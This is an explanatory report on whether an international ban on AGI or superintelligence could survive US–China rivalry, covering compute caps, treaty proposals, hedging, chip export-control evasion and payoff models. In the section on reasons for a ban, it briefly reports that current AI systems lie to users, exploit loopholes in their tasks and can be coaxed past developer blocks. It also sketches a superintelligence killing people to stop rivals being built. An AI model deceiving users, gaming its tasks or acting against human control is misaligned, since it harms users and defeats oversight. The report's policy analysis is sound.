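# Can a ban on AGI hold against the incentive to race?

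## What a ban on AGI would forbid

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to agree to an international ban on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. The two leading states in AI, the United States and China, are strategic rivals, and each has reason to fear that the other will build such a system first. Many critics think a ban could not survive that fear. They argue that both states might be better off if both stopped, but that each would gain by continuing while the other stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument in order to dispute it.

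### The systems and the chips behind them

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions for a task, while an AI system learns the task from data, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. They train the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it scores better on some set of tasks. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the work that computer chips do, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A legal cap in FLOP limits how much computing may go into a model, and a cap in FLOP per second limits how fast the model may run.

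Compute is the main reason anyone thinks a ban could be enforced. Software costs almost nothing to copy and can cross borders instantly, whereas the chips for advanced AI are expensive, scarce and very hard to make. Aguirre, in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, compares them with enriched uranium. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion that the data centres for powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Such images show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are computing. Miotti also expects enforcement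 through hardware to be possible only for a limited time, because better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could within a few years make the necessary hardware too modest to monitor.

Proponents use compute as a stand-in for the level of ability they want to forbid, and they define that level differently. Miotti's earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, require human-level performance across all cognitive domains in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A system that matched people at law, mathematics and programming but failed at long-term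 planning could count as AGI under Miotti's definition but not under MIRI's. Aguirre thinks "human-level" is a poor yardstick because it leaves open which humans and which abilities. He looks instead for three properties in one system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy but a narrow task, while a capable chatbot that acts only when asked has generality and intelligence but little autonomy. Full AGI, as he defines it, would combine all three at or above the level of top human performers.

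Many proposals name superintelligence as their target, which can make them sound more modest than they are. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent superintelligence, but their ban would also cover some kinds of AGI. It would stop development before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, because they fear such a system could produce superhuman successors within months or a few years, too fast for governments to react. The term can also confuse readers because the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general since September 2026, as does VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A statement from Washington about SI may therefore concern only present-day software.

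### Bans, pauses and pacing

A ban forbids a class of systems. A pause stops work for a set time or until the parties meet certain conditions. Pacing lets work continue at a limited speed.

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit of which Aguirre is executive director, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a longer pause in "Plan A", a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, halt frontier development in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Pacing is less demanding, and campaigners for a prohibition treat it as a start. When world leaders at the United Nations spoke of pacing and coordination in September 2026,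 Aguirre welcomed their words in *Statement* (2026) and asked for practical solutions to match the urgency. Critics of a ban object that a government that slows its own industry may lose its lead to a foreign programme, and this objection applies to pacing too.

The line between a ban and a pause is blurry. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals expect the restrictions to end, because broad limits also sacrifice the benefits of AI. FLI's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence also has an end condition, and its signatories disagree about whether it is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and reads it as a demand for adequate safety measures, in a comment that Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call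 for a Prohibition*. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023 and called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings have some merit, because a prohibition without an expiry date works as a ban until its conditions are met, and lasts forever if they can't be. Finke counts Aguirre among those who would never permit certain levels of capability, although the 2025 version of Aguirre's essay leaves room for humanity to decide otherwise once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions.

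Bans also differ in reach. A domestic ban binds developers in one country. Senator Bernie Sanders announced one for the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and called for a pause on advanced development, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* covers a British bill with a similar aim. Aguirre objects to relying on national law alone because developers can move abroad. Foreign competitors can also continue their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt, and Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing on anyone else, the MIRI group expects the next closest developer to catch up in probably a couple of years. These figures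 measure the time needed to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

### Why some people want a ban, and why others reject it

Proponents want a ban mainly because they fear losing control of AI. Training produces behaviour that no engineer has written, so developers cannot say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and they cannot give it a goal by editing its weights. Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. As evidence, they cite far weaker systems, which users can still coax into producing outputs that the developers tried to block, and which exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building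 a competitor, or incidentally, while pursuing other aims, and developers would then have no chance to try again.

Estimates of how likely this is are opinions about machines that nobody has observed. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Median forecasts for extinction often lie around 5%, according to Roussel and colleagues. The MIRI group replies that even 10% would be intolerable in any other field, and that nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller. That is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts the 10% figure. The starting point for the MIRI agreement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which concentrates on the danger. *Understanding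 as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that the case for acting also requires that a treaty be the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must conclude it now, and that the book argues for these two claims far less fully.

Other reasons for a ban hold even if developers can control what they build. Criminals or terrorists could use advanced AI for large cyberattacks or new biological weapons, and defence may be much harder than attack. States might also go to war over advanced AI. Aguirre expects that great powers would respond if an adversary were building a technology likely to give it a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could hold unrivalled economic and military power. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present course, one to ten people would have this control.

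These reasons do not all push a government in the same direction. A loss of control would ruin the state that built the system along with everyone else, so a government that believes in this risk has a selfish motive to stop. A government that fears domination may instead think that its surest protection against a rival's superintelligence is to have its own. Aguirre answers that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it to its makers. Much of the dispute over a ban depends on whether governments come to believe him.

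Opponents of a ban give different reasons. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026 on a post by the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denied that superintelligence is coming and said the danger lies in the people who control existing technology. Enthusiasts expect superintelligent systems to cure diseases and end scarcity, and they count every year of delay as a loss. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence it cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion, shortly after FLI's call for a prohibition. As Roussel and colleagues report it, the institute's argument concerns a halt by the United States alone. It works against an international ban only if China would refuse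 to join or would cheat. The heads of Nvidia and Meta also want to press ahead, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* notes, and President Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

### From a compute cap to a full agreement

Miotti's 2023 draft was written as a treaty, with articles that borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would prohibit any AI system whose development took more than a set amount of compute, and would separately prohibit AGI and superintelligence by name, for both civilian and military use. They would meet at least once a year to review the compute cap, since Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less and less compute. An international agency could lift the cap if there was compelling evidence that the agency could build such systems safely. The draft only obliged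 states to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency, so the prohibitions could take effect before there were inspectors to check compliance.

For superintelligence, Aguirre's March 2025 essay proposes hard limits on the compute used to build a model and the speed at which it runs, which security features in the chips could help enforce. For AGI, he relies on licensing and liability, because there is no agreed definition of AGI and a compute cap would have to be very low to catch it. Companies that built systems with all three of the dangerous properties he identifies would be liable for any harm regardless of fault, and in some cases their managers would face criminal charges. Developers of "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three, would face lighter rules. Under his plan, at least the United States and China must first each decide independently that they do not want superintelligence.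 They would then make an agreement to assure each other that neither is secretly developing it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. FLI soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Its poll found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. FLI ran that poll to support its own campaign,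 although Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, cite a Reuters/Ipsos survey as corroboration. The coalition is broad partly because the statement is short and leaves open how to define, verify or enforce the prohibition.

MIRI's researchers tried to fill that gap a month later with a proposed international agreement. In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present it as one form that the Statement's prohibition could take. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Members would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of compute and supervise many smaller ones. Because better algorithms can make AI more capable without larger runs, members would also restrict research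 that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, while permitting narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. To verify compliance, they would trace existing chips, track new ones from the factory and gather large clusters into facilities where inspectors could watch their use. Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and national intelligence services would help expose forbidden research and hidden sites. Members would use export controls and sanctions to hold back states that refused to take part, with narrowly targeted cyber or military operations as a last resort. A member could leave after twelve months' notice. The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of success in alignment research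 and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They believe the plan would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in 2025, and they warn that it becomes harder to carry out as chips spread and algorithms improve. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, so they suggest proceeding in stages, from joint commitments and secure communication channels to verified limits. Their agreement is the most detailed of these proposals, and the following sections examine its parts, beginning with the incentives that a ban itself creates.

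## How a ban creates the incentives that undermine it

A ban on AGI could increase what a state would gain by building it. In an open race, competitors are soon close behind any developer that makes a breakthrough. If everyone else has stopped, a state that carries on in secret could build a much longer lead. Other states can foresee this and will want protection, but some kinds of protection, such as a reserve of AI chips, would also make it easier for them to cheat. The agreement then needs further rules, which states have further reasons to break, so each remedy can create the need for another.

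### From rivalry to new rules

The regress starts with the belief that advanced AI will determine which countries are powerful. In December 2025, after arrests in a chip-smuggling case, US attorney Nicholas Ganjei said that the country that controls AI technology "will control the future" (TechRadar, *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. Signing a treaty would not by itself change their minds.

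A ban increases the reward for cheating because lawful competitors stop development. If the United States and China both stop and one secretly resumes for two years, it gains two years on the other. But a ban also makes development more expensive and riskier, since the violator has to hide its data centres, buy chips through front companies and risk punishment. Critics who consider only the larger reward therefore overstate the temptation to cheat.

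States that expect others to cheat will hedge. They might stockpile chips, keep a research team together or prepare plans to restart work quickly. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) expected the same after nuclear disarmament. He thought any "responsible" government would make sure it could get bomb material in a crisis, because it would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing so. Mutual doubt is enough to cause this, even if no government wants a war or intends to break the treaty first.

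A state that hedges against the ban's collapse needs much the same equipment as a state that violates it. Chips kept as insurance can train a forbidden model, and a team that is ready to restart can start early. Foreign inspectors who find a warehouse of idle chips cannot tell from them what the owner intends. Even an honest loss of chips can look suspicious. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "missing chips problem", in which a government lets some chips disappear and can plausibly deny that it took them.

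The parties may respond by capping reserves and restricting standby teams. These rules forbid things that states wanted for their own protection, so even a government with no wish to build AGI has a reason to evade them. It might hide chips because it fears a rival's secret project. If inspectors find the chips, the rival will probably conclude that the government had a secret project of its own.

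### What the regress is supposed to prove

The regress implies that bans lead to evasion. Some people draw the stronger conclusion that to ban AGI, governments must also ban the policies that reward building it, and then whatever motivates those policies. On this view, they would have to forbid chip reserves, then the military planning that makes a reserve look prudent, and eventually the rivalry between great powers. If all this were necessary, a ban would be hopeless. Scher and colleagues go part of the way by restricting research as well as large training runs, but they don't try to abolish rivalry.

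A ban on AGI can hold even if states still want to build it, just as laws against theft work tolerably well although people still want other people's money. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture by the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), offers a more sensible standard, which is that enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. Two states could meet it while still distrusting each other, provided each concluded that cheating would probably fail or do it more harm than good. Removing the desire for AGI plausibly becomes necessary only where detection and punishment are very weak. If inspectors had no chance of finding a secret project, the parties would have to rely on nobody wanting one.

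Hurwicz was writing about a question from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards. If the answer is more guards, someone has to guard them too. An AI treaty would face this problem with its inspectors, the agency that employed them and the governments that controlled the agency, since no world government stands above them. Hurwicz accepted that such a regress was logically possible but denied that it was inevitable. For example, guards can watch each other in a circle, so that the one who guards the treasure also watches the last guard in the chain. The United States and China could form a circle of two by inspecting each other. Hurwicz also relied on officials who are honest by conviction and on voters who can throw out corrupt supervisors. In an AI treaty, conscientious inspectors and whistleblowers could play the role of the honest officials, but voters can discipline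 only governments that hold free elections. Hurwicz mentioned Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that the authorities never enforced effectively, as a possible case of failure.

His lecture also exposes a gap in simple arguments that a ban would be stable. A situation is a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Hurwicz disagreed with some economists who regard such situations as self-enforcing, because the usual argument considers only the moves that the rules permit. The model by Roussel and colleagues lets each state either race or pause, but under a real treaty a state could also announce a pause and race in secret. Even if no state would gain by racing openly, one might gain by racing in secret. Roussel and colleagues accept that poor verification could make a moratorium unfeasible even if it served every state's interests.

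### Precautions that look like threats

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) explained how states that would all prefer peace can still end up arming against each other. The dilemma arises because many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Bars on a house's windows, by contrast, protect the householder without endangering anyone else. Jervis also explained why states hedge. A state would give up its power to break an agreement if others gave up theirs, but it has reason to keep that power if they keep theirs.

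The strength of these incentives depends on what the states want. Jervis compares two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers cooperation, and only mistrust prevents it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Supporters of a ban think that a government that understood superintelligence would be in the first game, or in an even safer one. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a government would have no incentive to rush towards its own destruction, and would help enforce a treaty out of fear for its own survival.

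This is the best reply to the regress because it addresses the motive behind it. If AGI is worthless to whoever builds it, a ban cannot increase its value. But the reply works only if governments are nearly certain of disaster. The same page includes the concession that some state might be reckless enough to cheat if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Roussel and colleagues report a median forecast of extinction close to 5%, so a government that accepted the typical forecast could still be tempted. A halt might also last decades, through changes of leadership, and Jervis points out that no government can bind its successors. If Anyone Builds It therefore calls for monitoring governments that remain unconvinced and, if necessary, using military force against them.

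The nuclear debate contains a similar exchange. Schelling predicted that in a world without nuclear weapons, a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding them, along with prepared strikes on each other's nuclear facilities. Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, because the first state to get a few weapons could coerce or attack the rest. In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), Alexander Bollfrass replied that the major powers would have disarmed only after concluding that a handful of nuclear weapons could not win a war. They would also have set up a swift conventional response to violations. They would therefore be less eager to rearm and less afraid of a rival doing so.

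For AI, how strong this reply is depends on why states signed. Those that signed mainly because they feared a rival's superintelligence would still want their own if the ban collapsed. The results of a hedge are also harder to predict for AI. States know how to build nuclear weapons, so Schelling could ask how many each could produce and how fast. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows how long it would take to build one with a reserve of chips. That might make a hedge less threatening, but a nervous government could just as easily assume that its rival was only weeks away.

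Not all hedges increase the temptation to cheat. Aarne and Petrie study proposed devices on AI chips that would either prove how owners had used the chips or block forbidden work altogether. If one state secretly found a way around a block, the others would need time to unlock their own chips, and the violator could extend its lead in the meantime. Under an agreement that relied on proof alone, the others could resume work as soon as they detected the violation, so cheating first would bring a smaller advantage. The ability to restart quickly is a hedge that supports the agreement in this case, unless a violator could win or cause a catastrophe before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 that this was not particularly plausible, since with nearly real-time checks the violator might have only hours before others responded.

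Jervis identified two conditions that make the security dilemma milder, and both apply to a ban. The first is that states can survive being cheated for a while, which lets them wait before reacting to an ambiguous sign. The second is that states can tell protective measures from threatening ones, which lets each protect itself without alarming the others and nearly abolishes the dilemma. His most obvious example of a defence was a fixed fortification, which cannot occupy a neighbour's land. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a chip reserve that foreign inspectors have sealed and can watch, because its owner, unlike the owner of a hidden reserve, could not use it without giving warning.

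### When the regress stops

Whether the regress defeats a ban depends on how much new temptation each remedy creates. The following calculation is this text's own illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that a ban creates one unit of temptation to cheat, and that one unit of countermeasures cancels it. Suppose also that each unit of countermeasures gives back r units of new temptation. Cancelling these takes another r units of countermeasures, which give back r × r units, and so on. The total amount of countermeasures needed is

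1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), as long as r is less than 1.

If r is 0.5, the total is 2 units, and if r is 0.9, it is 10. If r is 1 or more, no finite amount is enough. The rounds never end, but when r is below 1, they shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. The regress therefore defeats the ban only if r is 1 or more, or if the total is more than states can manage. For example, states that can manage at most 8 units would fail if r were 0.9 but succeed if it were 0.85.

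States would find it hard to tell from experience which case they were in. After five rounds, states facing an r of 0.9 would have used about 4.1 units and be 41% of the way to a stable ban. States facing an r of 1 would have used 5 units and would never reach one. A growing number of rules is therefore weak evidence that a ban must fail.

In practice, r would differ from one measure to the next. Cameras in a declared data centre might give a state little new reason to cheat, whereas a rival's secret chip reserve could give it a lot. A measure could even have a negative r, if it cancelled the temptation it was meant for and also reduced others. r would also change over time. It might fall as inspectors closed the easiest loopholes, or rise as AI became cheaper to build and reserves of a given size became more dangerous.

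### American chip controls as a test

No group of states has yet tried to ban AGI, but the United States has spent four years trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China. It announced sweeping restrictions in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips just below the legal limits, and a year later Washington tightened the limits to cover them, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. American officials also extended the licensing rules to more destinations because they had seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted goods through other countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

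Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The rules restricted where chips went but not who used them, so a customer in Shenzhen could lawfully log in to a data centre in Malaysia, as The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* explains. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global estimate in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

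Washington moved against this practice in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts serving such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, and the Commerce Department may penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Chip designers in Israel will face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Controls on shipments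 to China have grown into controls on companies in many countries, and those companies now have their own reasons to look for a way around them.

Outright smuggling has also grown, because the controls make contraband chips valuable. In the largest known case, American prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro diverted about $2.5 billion of technology to China. They allegedly peeled labels off real servers with a hair dryer and stuck them on dummies to fool inspectors. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes plans for data centres in western China that could hold 115,000 restricted processors, and American officials think smugglers have already brought in at least that many. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often left inspections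 to local salespeople, who had an interest in selling more, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

China's main hedge has been to make its own chips. Its companies intensified this work after the first restrictions, and the Trump administration loosened one of those restrictions partly because it was worried about the competition. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. President Trump said the sales would help American firms stay ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

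Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May 2026 the US had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, who had asked for 3.4 million. Far fewer arrived. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October and has since stopped all shipments, according to BusinessToday's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. These sales were too small and too brief to show whether access to American chips weakens China's effort to replace them. Chinese regulators had in any case considered requiring companies that import the H200 to buy domestic chips too, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In September 2026 Huawei brought its next AI chip forward by nine months, to early 2027.

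The evasion does not show that the controls have failed. In December 2025, the Republican congressman John Moolenaar argued that Huawei's apparent progress depended on a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product would be worse (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). An analyst told AFP a year later that Chinese companies were still training models on advanced Nvidia chips. If so, they have not yet replaced what the controls are meant to deny them. Known smuggling is also small compared with demand, since the officials' minimum of 115,000 smuggled chips is about 3% of the 3.4 million that Chinese buyers sought in half a year. This comparison is crude because buyers may have asked for more than they needed, the true number of smuggled chips may be much higher, and rented chips are not counted.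 Still, it suggests that evasion has made up for only part of what the controls withheld. This evidence does not give a value for r, but it is consistent with a regress that is costly but still under control.

A mutual ban would be easier to enforce than these controls in some ways and harder in others. China never agreed to the American rules, and nothing in Chinese law stops local vendors from selling the chips. According to GZERO Media, Chinese universities and research institutes have bought them openly enough for the purchases to appear in public records. Under a mutual ban, Beijing would have a duty to stop such sales, and a secret project could not buy chips openly. The United States also kept developing AI while it restricted China, so Chinese companies had to evade the controls to keep up. A ban that both sides obeyed would remove that defensive motive.

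A trade control, however, can leak and still succeed if it keeps the rival behind, whereas a ban fails if a single project gets enough chips to build what it forbids. A secret developer could also gain a much larger lead than a smuggler's customer can hope for today. The export controls are therefore good evidence about smuggling, loopholes and substitutes, but little evidence about how rival states would behave after both had stopped.

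### Where states could cut the loop

States could try to reduce r in several ways, starting with changing the payoffs. Jervis advised making cooperation more rewarding and exploitation less so. For a ban, this could mean sharing the benefits of permitted AI, or ensuring that a state has time to recover if its rival cheats. Persuading governments that superintelligence would be uncontrollable would have a larger effect than either, if it worked.

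A treaty could set rules for hedges as well as for AGI. Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings (2012), wanted any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to include clear rules on how major powers might rearm after a violation. An AI treaty could likewise state how many reserve chips a party may keep, where it must keep them, and when it may use them. Each party would then know which preparations to expect from the others, and a hidden reserve would be a violation regardless of intent. But a generous allowance could shorten the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to get from its first forbidden step to a finished system.

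Faster detection reduces the lead a violator can build and makes other states less anxious to hedge. Punishment can make cheating a bad bet even for a government that expects great benefits from AGI. But a threat to bomb illegal data centres gives a violator more reason to hide or defend them, so severe penalties can worsen the regress if inspectors are unlikely to find violations.

If more countries joined the ban, a violator would have fewer places to rent chips or move its researchers. The US experience in Southeast Asia suggests that this matters, because Chinese companies found computing power there when they could not buy it at home. Countries that profit from such business will want something in return for giving it up, and pressuring them through the chip supply chain could encourage them to look for other suppliers.

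## When a state gains by racing and when by restraint

If states are in Jervis's Prisoner's Dilemma, a ban has to overcome a constant temptation to cheat, whereas in his Stag Hunt it mainly has to build trust between them. A fairly small change in how dangerous a government thinks AI is can turn one game into the other.

### A worked example

This report's own example uses numbers chosen for simplicity. Two states each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race safely is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe gives both states −4, whoever caused it. The chance of catastrophe is q if one state races and s if both do, and s is higher because racers skimp on safety when a competitor is close behind.

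Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing it 0, and a catastrophe −4. If one state races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability q. Its expected payoff is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4), or 1 − 5q, while the state that holds back can expect −4q. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is s and each wins half the time when there is none, so each can expect 0.5 − 4.5s.

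| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Hold back against a racer | Both race | Both hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05, s = 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| q = 0.20, s = 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.80 | −0.625 | 0.50 | Stag Hunt |
| q = 0.20, s = 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.80 | −1.30 | 0.50 | Restraint is always best |

With the lowest risks, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, it gets 0.75 by racing and 0.50 by holding back, and if its rival races, it gets 0.05 and −0.20 respectively. Both therefore race and end up with a tenth of what they would have had if both had held back. When q is 0.20 and s is 0.25, a state prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but races if it expects its rival to race. If s rises to 0.40, holding back is better even against a rival that races, because joining the race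 would add so much danger.

Mutual restraint becomes self-enforcing when q passes 0.10, whatever the value of s, because racing alone is then worth no more than 0.5. A ban is therefore secure only if a possible violator believes that its own project would be dangerous even with nobody else racing, and proof that a two-sided race would end in disaster is not enough. The violator might well doubt that danger, since a secret project without competitors could go slowly and test more, though it would also have fewer outside experts to catch its mistakes.

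Each government's choice depends on the risk it believes in. Suppose one government accepts the middle row of the table and its rival accepts the top row. The rival will race whatever the first does. If the first government knows this, it will race too, because its payoff is −0.625 if it races and −0.80 if it holds back. Convincing only one government of the danger would therefore achieve little, and even two convinced governments could race if neither knew the other was convinced.

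How much a state needs to trust its rival in the Stag Hunt varies a great deal. In the middle row, it should hold back if it sees at least a 26% chance that its rival will too. If q were 0.11 and s were 0.15, just past the turning point, it would need to be 84% sure that its rival would hold back. The turning point depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If governments valued a catastrophe at −9, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a 5% risk.

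### Rewards, risks and time

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a similar model at RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B, but both lose c if either has accelerated. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of coming first.

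Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. If winning is worth A and losing is worth B, the expected gain before costs is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain exceeds the cost c, and in a coordination game if it is less than c. In a coordination game, they may both accelerate or both keep to the baseline. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 2, and any cost above 2 makes joint restraint stable.

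Restraint against a racer is never the best choice in this model. Once one country accelerates, both incur c in full, so the other may as well compete for the prize. Abraham and colleagues mention a possible extension in which the risk rises when both accelerate. Whether the model should include this depends on the source of the danger. A second racer may not add much if the danger comes mainly from the first system that escapes control, but it could make things much worse if the danger comes from corner-cutting under pressure or from war between the racers.

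In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If it does not arrive, which has probability p in each round, the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. When each country commits to one pace, restraint holds if the baseline pace earns more per round than accelerating alone, by at least (1 − p)/p times the net gain from racing. The required advantage is a ninth of that gain when p is 0.9 and the whole gain when p is 0.5.

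If countries can respond to each other's past choices, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently after a violation. This threat is weak when AGI is about to arrive, because the punishment would come too late. Both results suggest that restraint is easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant, although governments may then see less reason for it. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Its restrained option is continued development at an ordinary pace, so it applies more directly to limits on pace than to a ban.

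### How much trust fearful states need

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous even for the likely winner.

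A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the leader finished its superintelligence project. The leader could avoid this danger only if the rival had not understood the importance of superintelligence, could not see the project's progress, or thought it could win the race itself. If the rival had not understood superintelligence's importance, there would be little reason to race. Keeping such a large project secret would be very difficult, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, so the leader would have no spare time for safety.

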